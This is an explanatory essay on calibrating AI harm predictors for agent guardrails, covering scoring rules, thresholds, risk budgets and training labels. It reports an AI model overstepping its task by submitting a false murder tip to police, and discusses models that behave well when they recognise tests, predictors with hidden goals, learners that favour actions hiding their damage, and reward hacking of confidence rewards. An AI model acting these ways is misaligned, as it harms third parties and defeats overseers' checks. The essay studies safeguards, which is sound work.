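# Calibrated probabilities of harm from AI actions, and whether calibration holds in new situations

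## What does it mean for a probability of harm to be calibrated?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages, spend money and fill in web forms. Some of these actions do damage, and people rarely have time to check each one before it happens. One proposed safeguard uses a separate model to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and a rule that stops the action when the estimate is too high. The estimates are calibrated if about 10% of the actions rated 10% likely to cause harm turn out harmful, and the same holds at every other level. If the rule allows actions rated 10% but half of them turn out harmful, it lets through far more damage than its designers meant to accept.

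On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the things Claude should not have done, and someone clearly should have estimated the risk of doing so beforehand.

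### Actions, harm events and guardrails

An *action* is anything an agent does that can have effects outside the conversation, such as submitting a form, deleting a file or releasing an answer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the non-profit LawZero have proposed a design for a model that would predict harm without pursuing aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats releasing an answer as a candidate action whose harm the model has to predict.

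A *harm event* is a stated outcome that either happens or does not happen within a stated time. "This is dangerous" is not a harm event, because nobody could check a week later whether it came true. In the police tip case, the probability depends on how the event is worded. According to Fortune, the police found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them as a lead. So the event "a false statement enters the police tip records within a day" happened, but the event "a detective follows up the tip within a month" did not. These two events may well have had very different probabilities, both correct, even though they concern the same click. Bengio and colleagues leave it to human designers to choose the true-or-false event to which their theory is applied. They call choosing the right event a very difficult normative question and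 do not try to answer it.

A *harm predictor* is any model that outputs a probability that an action, if carried out, leads to the harm event. A *guardrail* is the mechanism around it that uses that output to allow the action, block it or refer it to a person. Many guardrails have no probability to use. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) observe in *ProbGuard* that most guardrails, including the widely used Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, sort text into discrete safety labels. An output of only "safe" or "harmful", with no degree of confidence, is a *binary verdict*. A list of forbidden acts is cruder still. The Philadelphia test had one, which barred the model from buying things, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's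 *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The words "if carried out" in the definition of a harm predictor matter more than they seem to. In the notation of causal modelling the wanted quantity is

P(H | do(a), c)

where H is the harm event, a the action, c everything known about the context, and "do" marks that the agent really performs the action. Three other quantities resemble it.

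A probability of harm can be calibrated to the frequency of harm among *proposed* actions, including those that are blocked. Suppose human reviewers block 95% of an agent's deletion commands and let through the other 5%, picked more or less at random. If one in five of the executed commands destroys needed data, then 1% of the proposed commands cause harm. A model that learned from those records would output 1% for a command whose risk, once executed, is 20%. A guardrail that relied on that estimate to replace the reviewers would remove the blocking that kept the figure low.

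A probability of harm can also mean the probability that a person or classifier would label the output unsafe. ProbGuard, by Huang and colleagues, estimates the probability that an automated judge will label a half-written response unsafe once it is complete. This is useful for stopping a bad answer early, but it doesn't estimate what happens in the world after the answer goes out.

The last is the harm that the action *adds*. If the data would have a 1% chance of being lost anyway and the action raises that to 2%, the chance of harm if the action is carried out is 2%, but half of that risk exists without the action. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues corrects for this by comparing the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the action, and it withholds the output when the difference exceeds a set threshold. In the example, the difference is about 0.7. The comparison still depends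 on two probabilities of harm, one for acting and one for abstaining, and an error in either affects the result.

### One thousand actions

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook on fast decision models, gives the usual definition of calibration. For a predictor f, an input X and an outcome Y coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every value p.

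A predictor is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the harm occurs. Among all the cases where it output 30%, the harm should have occurred in 30%, and the same should hold for every other value it gives. Calibration differs from *discrimination*, which is how well the predictor ranks harmful actions above harmless ones, whatever probabilities it gives them.

Two forecasters rate the same 1,000 actions, of which 76 cause harm. Forecaster A gives 800 of them a 2% probability of harm, and 16 of those cause harm. It gives the other 200 a 30% probability, and 60 of those cause harm. Since 16 is 2% of 800 and 60 is 30% of 200, A is perfectly calibrated on these actions. Forecaster B gives all 1,000 a 7.6% probability, and is also perfectly calibrated because 7.6% of them cause harm.

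B's ratings are still useless for choosing between actions. A guardrail that blocks everything rated above 10% would stop 60 of the 76 harms if it used A's ratings, but it would also block 140 harmless actions. With B's ratings, it would block nothing. When one harmful and one harmless action are picked at random, A rates the harmful one higher in 67% of pairs, the same in 30% and lower in 3%, while B always rates both the same. Roitman makes the same point about a spam filter that always outputs the overall share of spam, which is perfectly calibrated but "completely uninformative".

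The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, so we add two that are badly calibrated. Forecaster C sorts the actions into the same groups as A but badly understates the danger, assigning a 0.1% probability of harm to the 800 and 5% to the 200. Forecaster D gives a higher probability of harm to the safer 800 actions (9%) than to the riskier 200 (2%).

| Forecaster | Rating of the 800 | Rating of the 200 | ECE, one group per rating | ECE, ten equal bins | Brier score | Log score |
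|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.201 |
| B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.269 |
| C | 0.1% | 5% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.298 |
| D | 9% | 2% | 0.112 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.350 |

Lower is better in all four score columns. No forecaster ever gives a probability above 50%, so a 50% cut-off would turn all 1,000 of each forecaster's ratings into "safe" verdicts and give every forecaster the same accuracy, 92.4%.

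The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Among the 800 actions to which A gives a probability of 0.02, each of the 16 harmful ones adds (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96, to the total squared error, and each of the 784 harmless ones adds almost nothing. Among the 200 given a probability of 0.3, each of the 60 harmful actions adds 0.49 and each of the 140 harmless ones adds 0.09. The total is 57.7, which averages 0.058 over the 1,000 actions. The same calculation for B gives 0.070.

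The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but simple algebra separates the two. The calculation for all four forecasters starts from 0.0702, the variance of the outcomes, which is also B's score because B knows only the overall rate. A's score is lower by 0.0125 because it sorts the actions into groups with different rates of harm. C sorts them just as well and gets the same reduction, but its wrong probabilities add 0.0128, so it ends up with about the same score as B. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't distinguish a forecaster who knows only the overall rate from one who sorts well but understates the risk. This difference matters a lot for a guardrail, because anyone with a record of outcomes could turn C into A by reading 2% wherever C gives 0.1%, and 30% wherever it gives 5%. Relabelling can't make B informative, because B gives every action the same probability.

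The *log score* charges each forecast the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what in fact happened:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ( yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) )

The log score separates C from B because it punishes confident error much more heavily than the Brier score does. When a harm that C rated at 0.1% occurs, the Brier penalty is just under 1, the maximum for a single forecast. The log penalty is 6.9, and it would be infinite if C had rated the harm at exactly zero. The 16 harms that C rated at 0.1% make up more than a third of its total log penalty. For this reason, Roitman recommends the log score where catastrophic false confidence is the main worry, as it is with missed harms. Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

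*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration and nothing else. It sorts the forecasts into groups of similar value and averages the gap between forecast and frequency:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of actions in group k, fₖ is the share of them that caused harm, and pₖ is their average rating. A and B both correctly score zero, which shows that ratings made with no knowledge of the particular action can still have an excellent ECE. C's ratings are 1.9 points too low for the 800 actions and 25 points too low for the 200, so its ECE is the weighted average, 6.5 points.

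The choice of groups can hide an error completely. Huang and colleagues follow a common convention and divide the scale into ten equal bins, 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Both of D's ratings fall into the lowest bin, where the average rating and the frequency of harm are both 7.6%, so D gets a perfect ECE of 0 even though its ranking is reversed. With one group per rating, its ECE is 0.112. This can happen in practice because, where harm is uncommon, most sensible estimates lie below 10%, and the differences a guardrail needs to detect all fall within a single bin. An ECE for a harm predictor means little unless it is reported with the bins and a measure of discrimination.

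Scores also can't be compared across different definitions of the outcome. ProbGuard compares each forecast with the share of unsafe results among 16 sampled continuations of the same text, whereas the outcome for each of the thousand actions is either 1 (harm) or 0 (no harm). A perfect predictor of the share of unsafe continuations could score close to zero on ProbGuard's version of the Brier score. On the thousand actions, a forecaster that knows only which of A's two groups each action belongs to cannot score below 0.058, because some of the actions at 2% cause harm and most of those at 30% do not.

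### Frequency and belief

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but for a single action among the riskier 200, A assigns a 30% probability of harm and B assigns 7.6%. Which probability is right for that action depends on what we take a probability to mean.

A probability of harm can be read as a long-run frequency. A's 30% then describes a group of 200 actions, and B's 7.6% describes a group of 1,000 that includes the same action, so the two figures don't conflict. An advantage of this reading is that one can check the probability by counting, if there are enough cases. By the standard formula for estimating a proportion, which Roitman sets out for repeated yes-or-no answers, it takes about 750 cases to estimate a true rate of 2% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, so A's group of 800 is just large enough.

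The group is often hard to obtain. Huang and colleagues can create one by restarting the same half-written response 16 times and seeing how it ends, but nobody can submit the same tip to the same police department 16 times in unchanged conditions. For most actions, the group has to consist of other actions that somebody judges similar, such as form submissions or messages to public authorities, and a different judgement of similarity gives a different frequency.

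On the other reading, the number is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the available evidence supports the claim that harm will follow. It applies to an action that happens once. In the Philadelphia case, some of the evidence was on the page. The tip referred to "someone matching the description", but Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's report, says the website gave no description of a perpetrator. Anyone who had read both could be nearly certain that submitting the form would put a false statement into the tip records. Whether a detective would then act on it depended on a spam check that probably wasn't visible from the page, and an estimate of, say, 20% might have been reasonable. The tip got no further, but that doesn't refute such an estimate, just as one dry day doesn't refute a 20% chance of rain.

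Bengio and colleagues use the belief reading and distinguish three things: the true process that generates events, P\*, which nobody knows; the *Bayesian posterior*, Pₙ, which results from updating prior probabilities on n pieces of data by Bayes' rule; and Q, the trained model's output, which approximates the posterior as well as its computing power allows. A harm estimate can therefore go wrong in two ways. The model may approximate the posterior poorly, which more computation would help with. Or the posterior itself may be inaccurate because the data are too few or the prior is bad, in which case even a model that reproduced it exactly would be wrong about the world. Their safety theorem covers danger relative to the posterior, and they write that the theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

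Probabilities of harm are calibrated when they match how often harm actually occurs. Anyone whose probabilities are consistent will expect them to be calibrated. For example, someone who believes that each of a thousand actions has a 2% chance of causing harm must expect about 20 harms, even if the true rate is 10%. Testing calibration therefore requires counting the actual harms. Even then, a forecaster can match the count while ignoring all the evidence that distinguishes one action from another.

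### Calibrated on which situations?

A's ratings matched the harm counts on one particular set of a thousand actions. Suppose that half of the 800 low-risk actions in that set were file edits, which caused 1 of the 16 harms, and half were form submissions, which caused the other 15. The true rates are then 0.25% for edits and 3.75% for submissions, so A's rating of 2% is correct on average but too high for edits and too low for submissions. If A rated the actions of an agent that only submitted forms of this kind, harm would occur almost twice as often as A's rating implies, even though neither A nor the forms had changed.

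A predictor is calibrated with respect to a particular set of situations. When a developer reports that a harm predictor is calibrated, the report applies to the situations in the test set. Whether the predictor stays calibrated in use depends on how the situations it meets there differ from those in the test. Such a difference is called a *distribution shift*, and statisticians distinguish three kinds by what changes.

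With *new inputs* (covariate shift), the agent meets different actions and contexts, but the chance of harm from each action in its context stays the same. This happens when A moves from mixed work to forms alone. With a *new base rate* (label shift), harm becomes more or less common overall, but harmful actions look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. This happens when attackers send ten times as many of the same malicious requests. With a *new relation between action and harm* (concept shift), the same action in what looks like the same context has a different chance of harm. This happens when a police department switches off its spam filter, and a tip that the filter would have stopped now reaches a detective.

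## What does a probability allow that a yes-or-no verdict does not?

A guardrail has to turn a probability of harm into a decision, and the right decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that blocking a safe action costs B, mostly in lost work, that allowing a harmful action costs L, and that a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of harm is p, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it wastes B whenever the action was safe. Allowing has an expected cost of pL. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

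p > B / (B + L)

### One probability, many thresholds

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and there is a 0.2% chance that somebody needs the data in it. On a developer's test machine, where B is $50 and L is $9,950, the threshold is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so the guardrail should allow the command. With the same 0.2% estimate, it should block the command on a hospital's servers, where B is still $50 but L is $49,999,950, because the threshold there is one in a million.

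A binary verdict has a threshold built in. A guard model that outputs "harmful" whenever harm is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%, which is right only if L equals B, meaning that allowing a harmful action is exactly as bad as blocking a harmless one.

Forecasters A and C rated the same thousand actions. A correctly gave 800 of them a 2% chance of harm and the other 200 a 30% chance, while C gave the two groups 0.1% and 5%. The yes-or-no verdict in the last row of the table uses a fixed threshold, so it labels the riskier 200 "harmful" and the other 800 "safe", whatever the stakes.

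| What the guardrail uses | Total cost if L = $450 (threshold 10%) | Total cost if L = $9,950 (threshold 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | $14,200 | $46,200 |
| C's probabilities | $34,200 | $166,200 |
| The fixed verdict | $14,200 | $166,200 |

At the lower stakes, the verdict does exactly as well as A's probabilities, so the probabilities would be unnecessary if the stakes never changed. At the higher stakes, even a 2% risk is too much. A guardrail using A's probabilities blocks every action, while one using the verdict still allows 800, 16 of which cause harm. But blocking every action leaves the agent of little use. If a sharper predictor could distinguish half of the 800 as file edits with a risk of only 0.25%, the guardrail could allow those and reduce the total to $36,200.

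C's row shows that a badly calibrated probability is of little use. If a predictor rates an action's risk at 0.4% when the true risk is 4%, a guardrail with a 0.5% threshold allows it, at an expected loss of 0.04 × $9,950 = $398. Blocking it would have cost 0.96 × $50 = $48. The opposite mistake, rating a 0.4% risk at 4%, wastes only about $10, because blocking costs $49.80 and allowing would have cost $39.80. Rating a 60% risk at 10% costs nothing, because the guardrail blocks the action either way. Calibration therefore matters most around the guardrail's threshold.

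A single overestimate can waste no more than B, but overestimates can add up because most actions are harmless. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists among the open problems how to avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

### Asking a person, or withholding the answer

A guardrail can also refer an action to a person. Suppose a review costs $10, including the delay, and the reviewer always gets it right. Referral then costs $10 whatever the risk, so it is the cheapest option when allowing and blocking both have an expected cost above $10. With B at $50 and L at $9,950, the guardrail should allow actions whose probability of harm is below about 0.1%, block those above 80% and refer everything in between. Review saves the most at 0.5%, where allowing and blocking each have an expected cost of just under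 $50, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

Reviewers' mistakes change the answer a lot. If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, each referral carries an extra expected cost of 0.1 × p × $9,950. Referral is then the best choice only when p is between about 0.11% and 3.8%, and above that range blocking without review is better. A guard model with a third label, "unsure", could also send cases to a reviewer, but its designers would have to fix two thresholds in advance instead of one, and both would be wrong as soon as reviewers became busier or less careful.

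When Bengio and colleagues' guardrail withholds an answer, it returns a "no prediction" symbol, which can trigger a safe fallback. They assume that withholding is cautious and leads to inaction, and they note that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database, and continuing carries a 3% risk of losing data while stopping carries a 5% risk. The simple rule would stop the agent because 3% is above the 0.5% threshold, even though continuing is safer. When inaction has its own risk, the guardrail should block an action only if its risk exceeds the risk of inaction by more than roughly B/L.

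The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues measures added risk in log-odds, which can give odd results if one threshold is used in very different situations. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by 0.69, while an answer that raises it from 40% to 50% raises them by only 0.41. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 100,000 times as much risk. Bengio and colleagues set a floor on probabilities before taking log-odds, so changes below the floor count as zero. This could keep the guardrail from withholding the first answer, but it would still release the second. If the background risk stays about the same, designers can choose a log-odds threshold that weighs the possible harm against the loss from withholding an answer.

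### Many small risks

An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of causing harm, has about a 93% chance of causing at least one harm (1 − 0.9²⁵). A thousand independent actions at 0.4% each would all fall below the 0.5% threshold, yet the chance of at least one harm would be about 98%.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. The thousand actions would cause four harms on average, at a cost of $39,800, while blocking them all would cost $49,800. If each harm is separate and repairable, the blocking rule already includes its cost, and deciding one action at a time is fine. But some harms can't be repaired, such as the loss of a company's only copy of its records. The operator then needs to limit the chance that such a harm ever happens, and a threshold for single actions doesn't limit that chance.

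One remedy is a budget for total risk. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so an operator who will accept a 1% chance over a whole project can subtract each allowed action's risk from 1% and stop the agent when nothing is left. The operator could instead divide the budget evenly, which for a thousand actions allows only 0.001% each, but a running total leaves more room for the few risky steps that a project may need, such as one at 0.4%. Both methods require a probability for each action, because yes-or-no verdicts can't be added up to give a total risk.

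Bengio and colleagues set one threshold for the risk of each answer and another for the residual risk of the whole deployment, because many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. Their safety argument depends on the total staying within its limit even for an ideal predictor, which they say must be checked or assumed for each deployment. They mention running budgets and budgets that reset after each episode, but leave both to future work. Resets need particular care because an agent that gets a new 1% risk budget every day and uses all of it has about a 97% chance of causing harm within a year, if the days are independent.

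Harms are often not independent, though. Suppose the 25 actions are deletions, each with a 10% risk, and the only danger is that the backup system isn't working. Then either all 25 destroy data or none do, and the chance of at least one harm is 10%, rather than the 93% it would be if the risks were independent. The average number of harms is 2.5 in both cases. Actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together, as when an agent copies a password into a log file and later publishes the log. A predictor can detect this only if its input includes the agent's earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues make the history of past queries an optional part of the context.

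The predictor's errors may not be independent either. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how unlikely a dangerous predictor would be with an imagined guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the possible predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. We think that caveat matters more than the figure, because a predictor that fails to recognise slow manipulation would probably make most of these errors together. The share of dangerous predictors could then be far closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

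### The guardrail that LawZero plans to build

LawZero calls its planned predictor Scientist AI. Bengio argues for checking every action because tests before release are only spot checks, and an AI system may behave well because it recognises the test.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, Scientist AI will evaluate the actions of other systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block any action whose estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, though their form is less clear. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the immediate goal was a guardrail attached to existing models, but that LawZero might instead build its method into other companies' systems or eventually offer a complete model of its own.

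The chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources to the project in July, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany. Evidence that the guardrail works is still missing. In early December 2026, LawZero's home page described Scientist AI as still in development and announced no product or test results. The papers on its research page include an overview of the theory and an experiment on whether language models detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but neither tests a guardrail.

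LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the theory's safety case concerns a predictor that develops hidden goals, and doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. Those mistakes also matter a great deal to a guardrail. Rating a 4% risk at 0.4% could easily be one, and it would still cost $350 more than blocking.

### The case for verdicts

Verdicts are easier to label and audit than probabilities. Two reviewers can agree that a command breaks a rule against signing in to accounts, but they can't tell just by looking at it that its risk is 3%. An auditor can check a verdict from a single case, but needs many similar cases to check a probability. Labelling is less of a problem than this suggests, because a predictor can learn probabilities from outcomes recorded only as "harm" or "no harm". If a guardrail logs both its probability and its threshold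 for every action, an auditor can check the resulting yes-or-no decisions like any other verdicts, and can also work out how a different threshold would have changed them. A clear rule still has an advantage for anyone who needs to know beforehand what the agent may do.

A probability can also look more precise than it is. A threshold of 0.5% is useful only if the predictor can tell 0.4% from 0.6%, and confirming a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 comparable cases. For a rate of one in a million, confirming it to within half its value takes about 15 million. A yes-or-no verdict has the same uncertainty but hides it, while a guardrail that has the probability can leave a margin for error. If estimates may be 0.2 percentage points too low, it can block at 0.3% instead of 0.5%. Bengio and colleagues recommend such a margin for the error in approximating the Bayesian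 posterior, though it wouldn't cover errors in the posterior itself.

We find this objection strongest when the stakes are very high. If the threshold is one in a million and the estimates may be off by one in a thousand, a safety margin large enough to cover that error blocks every action. The probability then has no advantage over a flat ban, which is simpler to enforce.

Finally, someone has to choose the threshold and be accountable for it. Setting B and L means judging whose losses count and how much, and the two losses often fall on different people. In Philadelphia, Anthropic would have lost one example task if the form had been blocked, while the false tip ended up in police records. Bengio and colleagues let the designer set the limit on total risk and say their framework describes the trade-off without resolving it.

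A yes-or-no verdict also requires a cut-off, and any cut-off t implies that allowing a harmful action is (1 − t)/t times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The two errors are equally bad at a cut-off of 50%, while allowing harm is nine times as bad at 10% and 199 times as bad at 0.5%. If the cut-off is stated, outsiders can see that ratio and object to it. A company that logs a risk of 0.4% and allows the action also leaves a record that it knew about the risk, which may be why some companies prefer a verdict of "safe".

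## How can a model be trained to give calibrated probabilities of harm?

A harm predictor learns from examples that each pair an action and its context with a label. Training adjusts the model until its outputs score well against the labels under some formula. The labels determine what the output is a probability of.

### Four sources of labels

Human ratings are the easiest labels to get for text. Suppose ten people read a message that an AI agent is about to send, and three call it harmful. A majority vote would label the message "safe" and discard the disagreement. Training on the 30% share instead lets a model learn which cases people dispute. But that 30% is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call the message harmful. The raters may agree about what the message would lead to and differ only on whether that counts as harm. Asking a thousand raters would make the 30% more precise,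 but it still wouldn't measure how often such messages cause harm.

A learned judge, usually another language model, is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues compared several judges with the annotations in PKU, a public dataset of prompts and responses labelled for safety. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the annotations on 79% of responses, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 80% and DeepSeek-R1 on 74%. GPT-5 flagged 99.6% of the responses annotated as unsafe, but also 41% of those annotated as safe. These figures imply that about half the responses were annotated as unsafe, while GPT-5 called about 70% unsafe. On the same texts, a predictor calibrated to the annotations would therefore give "unsafe" an average probability of about 50%, and one calibrated to GPT-5 would give it about 70%. Comparing the two sets of labels can't show which is closer to the rate of real damage.

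Designers can also simulate what happens next and count how often it ends badly, as ProbGuard does with half-written answers. Simulating an agent's actions requires a copy of its environment, such as a copy of the disk on which an engineer can test a deletion command. Simulation adds information about what may follow, but something must still judge each simulated outcome, and the judge's errors affect the count.

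Only labels based on observed outcomes record what actually happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect them for news events. The predictor sees only articles published before a cut-off date. A separate language model, the resolver, reads later articles and records whether the event happened, without seeing the forecast. The resolver can still make mistakes, but it uses evidence that didn't exist when the forecast was made, whereas a judge that rereads the predictor's information can pass on its own biases. For an agent's actions, a resolver might check the following week's server logs and customer complaints.

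Training on observed outcomes leaves out cases whose outcomes are not known in time. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting agents on questions asked one evening and checked the next. On average, they discarded 36% of the questions because they could not find an answer. Leaving out cases does little damage if the missing answers are similar to the known ones, but harms often take time to discover. Suppose 40 of 1,000 actions cause harm, and people discover only 10 of the harms within a day. If the training data leave out the other 30 as unresolved, they show 10 harms in 970 actions, or about 1%, when the true rate is 4%. The deadline in a harm event therefore has to allow time for people to discover the harm as well as for it to happen.

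### Blocked actions have no outcome

When the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Any system that learns from the results of its own choices has the same gap. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message router. Sending a message to one department shows whether that department was right, but if it was wrong, the router doesn't learn which one was right. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained a diagnostic agent on past hospital records, which hold results only for the tests that patients had. When the agent asked for any other test, it received a message that the test was unavailable and that it should choose something else.

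If the predictor underestimates the risk of some kind of action, a guardrail that relies on it allows the action, and the next round of training can correct the estimate only after harm has occurred. If the predictor overestimates the risk, the guardrail blocks the action, so its outcome is never observed and the estimate stays wrong. Filling in these missing outcomes with invented labels is worse than leaving them out. Recording every blocked action as harmful trains the new predictor to copy the old guardrail, and recording every one as harmless makes the most dangerous actions look safe.

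A better remedy is to run a small random sample of the blocked actions in a setting where the damage can be contained. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 database commands, and the operator runs 20 of them, chosen at random, on a copy of the database. If 3 of the 20 destroy needed data, the estimated risk among the blocked commands is 15%, and the operator can give each of the 20 a weight of 50 in the next training set. The estimate is crude, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, but it isn't biased by which commands the guardrail blocked.

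No responsible operator would let a model learn by trying dangerous actions when the harms are irreversible and there is no copy of the environment to practise on. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want safety guarantees that don't depend on dangerous exploration, so they derive cautious upper bounds on the probability of harm. Their method still needs a process that produces information about harm, which they leave to future work. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand, and suggest that a model could learn to translate a written safety rule into formal events.

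### When harm goes unrecorded

Even for actions that go ahead, the training data contain a record of harm rather than the harm itself. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the difficulty with a pair of theories. According to one, the label H is 1 when harm has occurred. According to the other, H is 1 when harm is *recorded* as having occurred. The theories agree about everything else. As long as recording works, they give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them:

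P(occurred | data) / P(recorded | data) = P(occurred) / P(recorded)

Suppose a learner starts with even odds on the "occurred" and "recorded" theories, and the odds are still even after it sees 10,000 correctly logged actions. Then an agent deletes a customer table along with the log that would have shown the deletion, so the action is labelled "no harm". If that label had a 10% chance under the "occurred" theory and a 90% chance under the "recorded" theory, the odds move to nine to one in favour of "recorded". The learner has reasoned correctly, because the labels do come from the recording process, but it now predicts whether harm will be recorded rather than whether it will occur. It will rate deleting a table and wiping the log as safer than deleting the table alone, and a guardrail that relies on it will favour actions that hide their damage.

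Bengio and colleagues propose keeping every sufficiently plausible theory and using the most cautious one. If the "occurred" theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before any false label has shifted the odds. This protection lasts only until the record first fails. It also does little about records that were poor from the start. A company that learns of harm only through complaints will collect too few harm labels for customers who rarely complain, and no single tampering event marks where its data went wrong.

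### Which scores reward the true probability?

Once the labels exist, the scoring formula determines which output earns the best score. Let p be the true probability of harm given everything the model can see, and r the probability it reports. Under the Brier score the penalty is (1 − r)² if harm happens and r² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

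The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p, so the best report is the true probability.

For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is

−p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (r − p) / (r(1 − r))

The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the penalty is again lowest at r = p.

The absolute difference |r − y|, where y is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is

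p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

The expected penalty is a straight line in the reported probability r. It rises with r when the true probability p is below 50%, so the best report is 0, and falls when p is above 50%, so the best report is 1. For an action with a 30% risk of harm, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0. A harm predictor trained this way would end up giving binary verdicts with a 50% cut-off.

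Rewarding a model only for being right has a similar effect. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise isn't a proper scoring rule, and predicts that it will make the model overconfident.

Proper scores agree on the best report but not on how bad each error is. Reporting 0.4% for a 4% risk adds 0.0013 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as reporting 53.6% for a 50% risk. Under the log score, the error at the low end costs about 22 times as much as the one in the middle. The reason is visible in a general formula for proper scores, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use to build some of their rewards:

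penalty = y ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − q) w(q) dq + (1 − y) ∫₀ʳ q w(q) dq

We can read q as the threshold of a guardrail that allows an action if r is below q and blocks it if r is above q. Allowing a harmful action incurs a loss of 1 − q, and blocking a safe one incurs a loss of q. A proper score adds up these losses over all thresholds, weighting each by w(q). The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score uses w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which gives a threshold of 0.5% about 50 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. The log score is therefore the more natural choice for a predictor whose guardrail will block at low risks.

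Turtel and colleagues designed one of their rewards, Beta(2,8), to emphasise low probabilities. But its weight peaks at 12.5%, and it gives thresholds below about 1.5% less weight than the Brier score does. A designer who knows that the guardrail will block actions at a 0.5% probability of harm would need a different weighting.

### A model can cheat when the event is its own answer

Much of the research on training language models for calibration concerns their confidence in their own answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models to answer a question and state their confidence c. The reward depended on c and on whether the answer was right. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model answered correctly after training on questions about supplied documents.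 The researchers had removed two of the documents at random.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Negative Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

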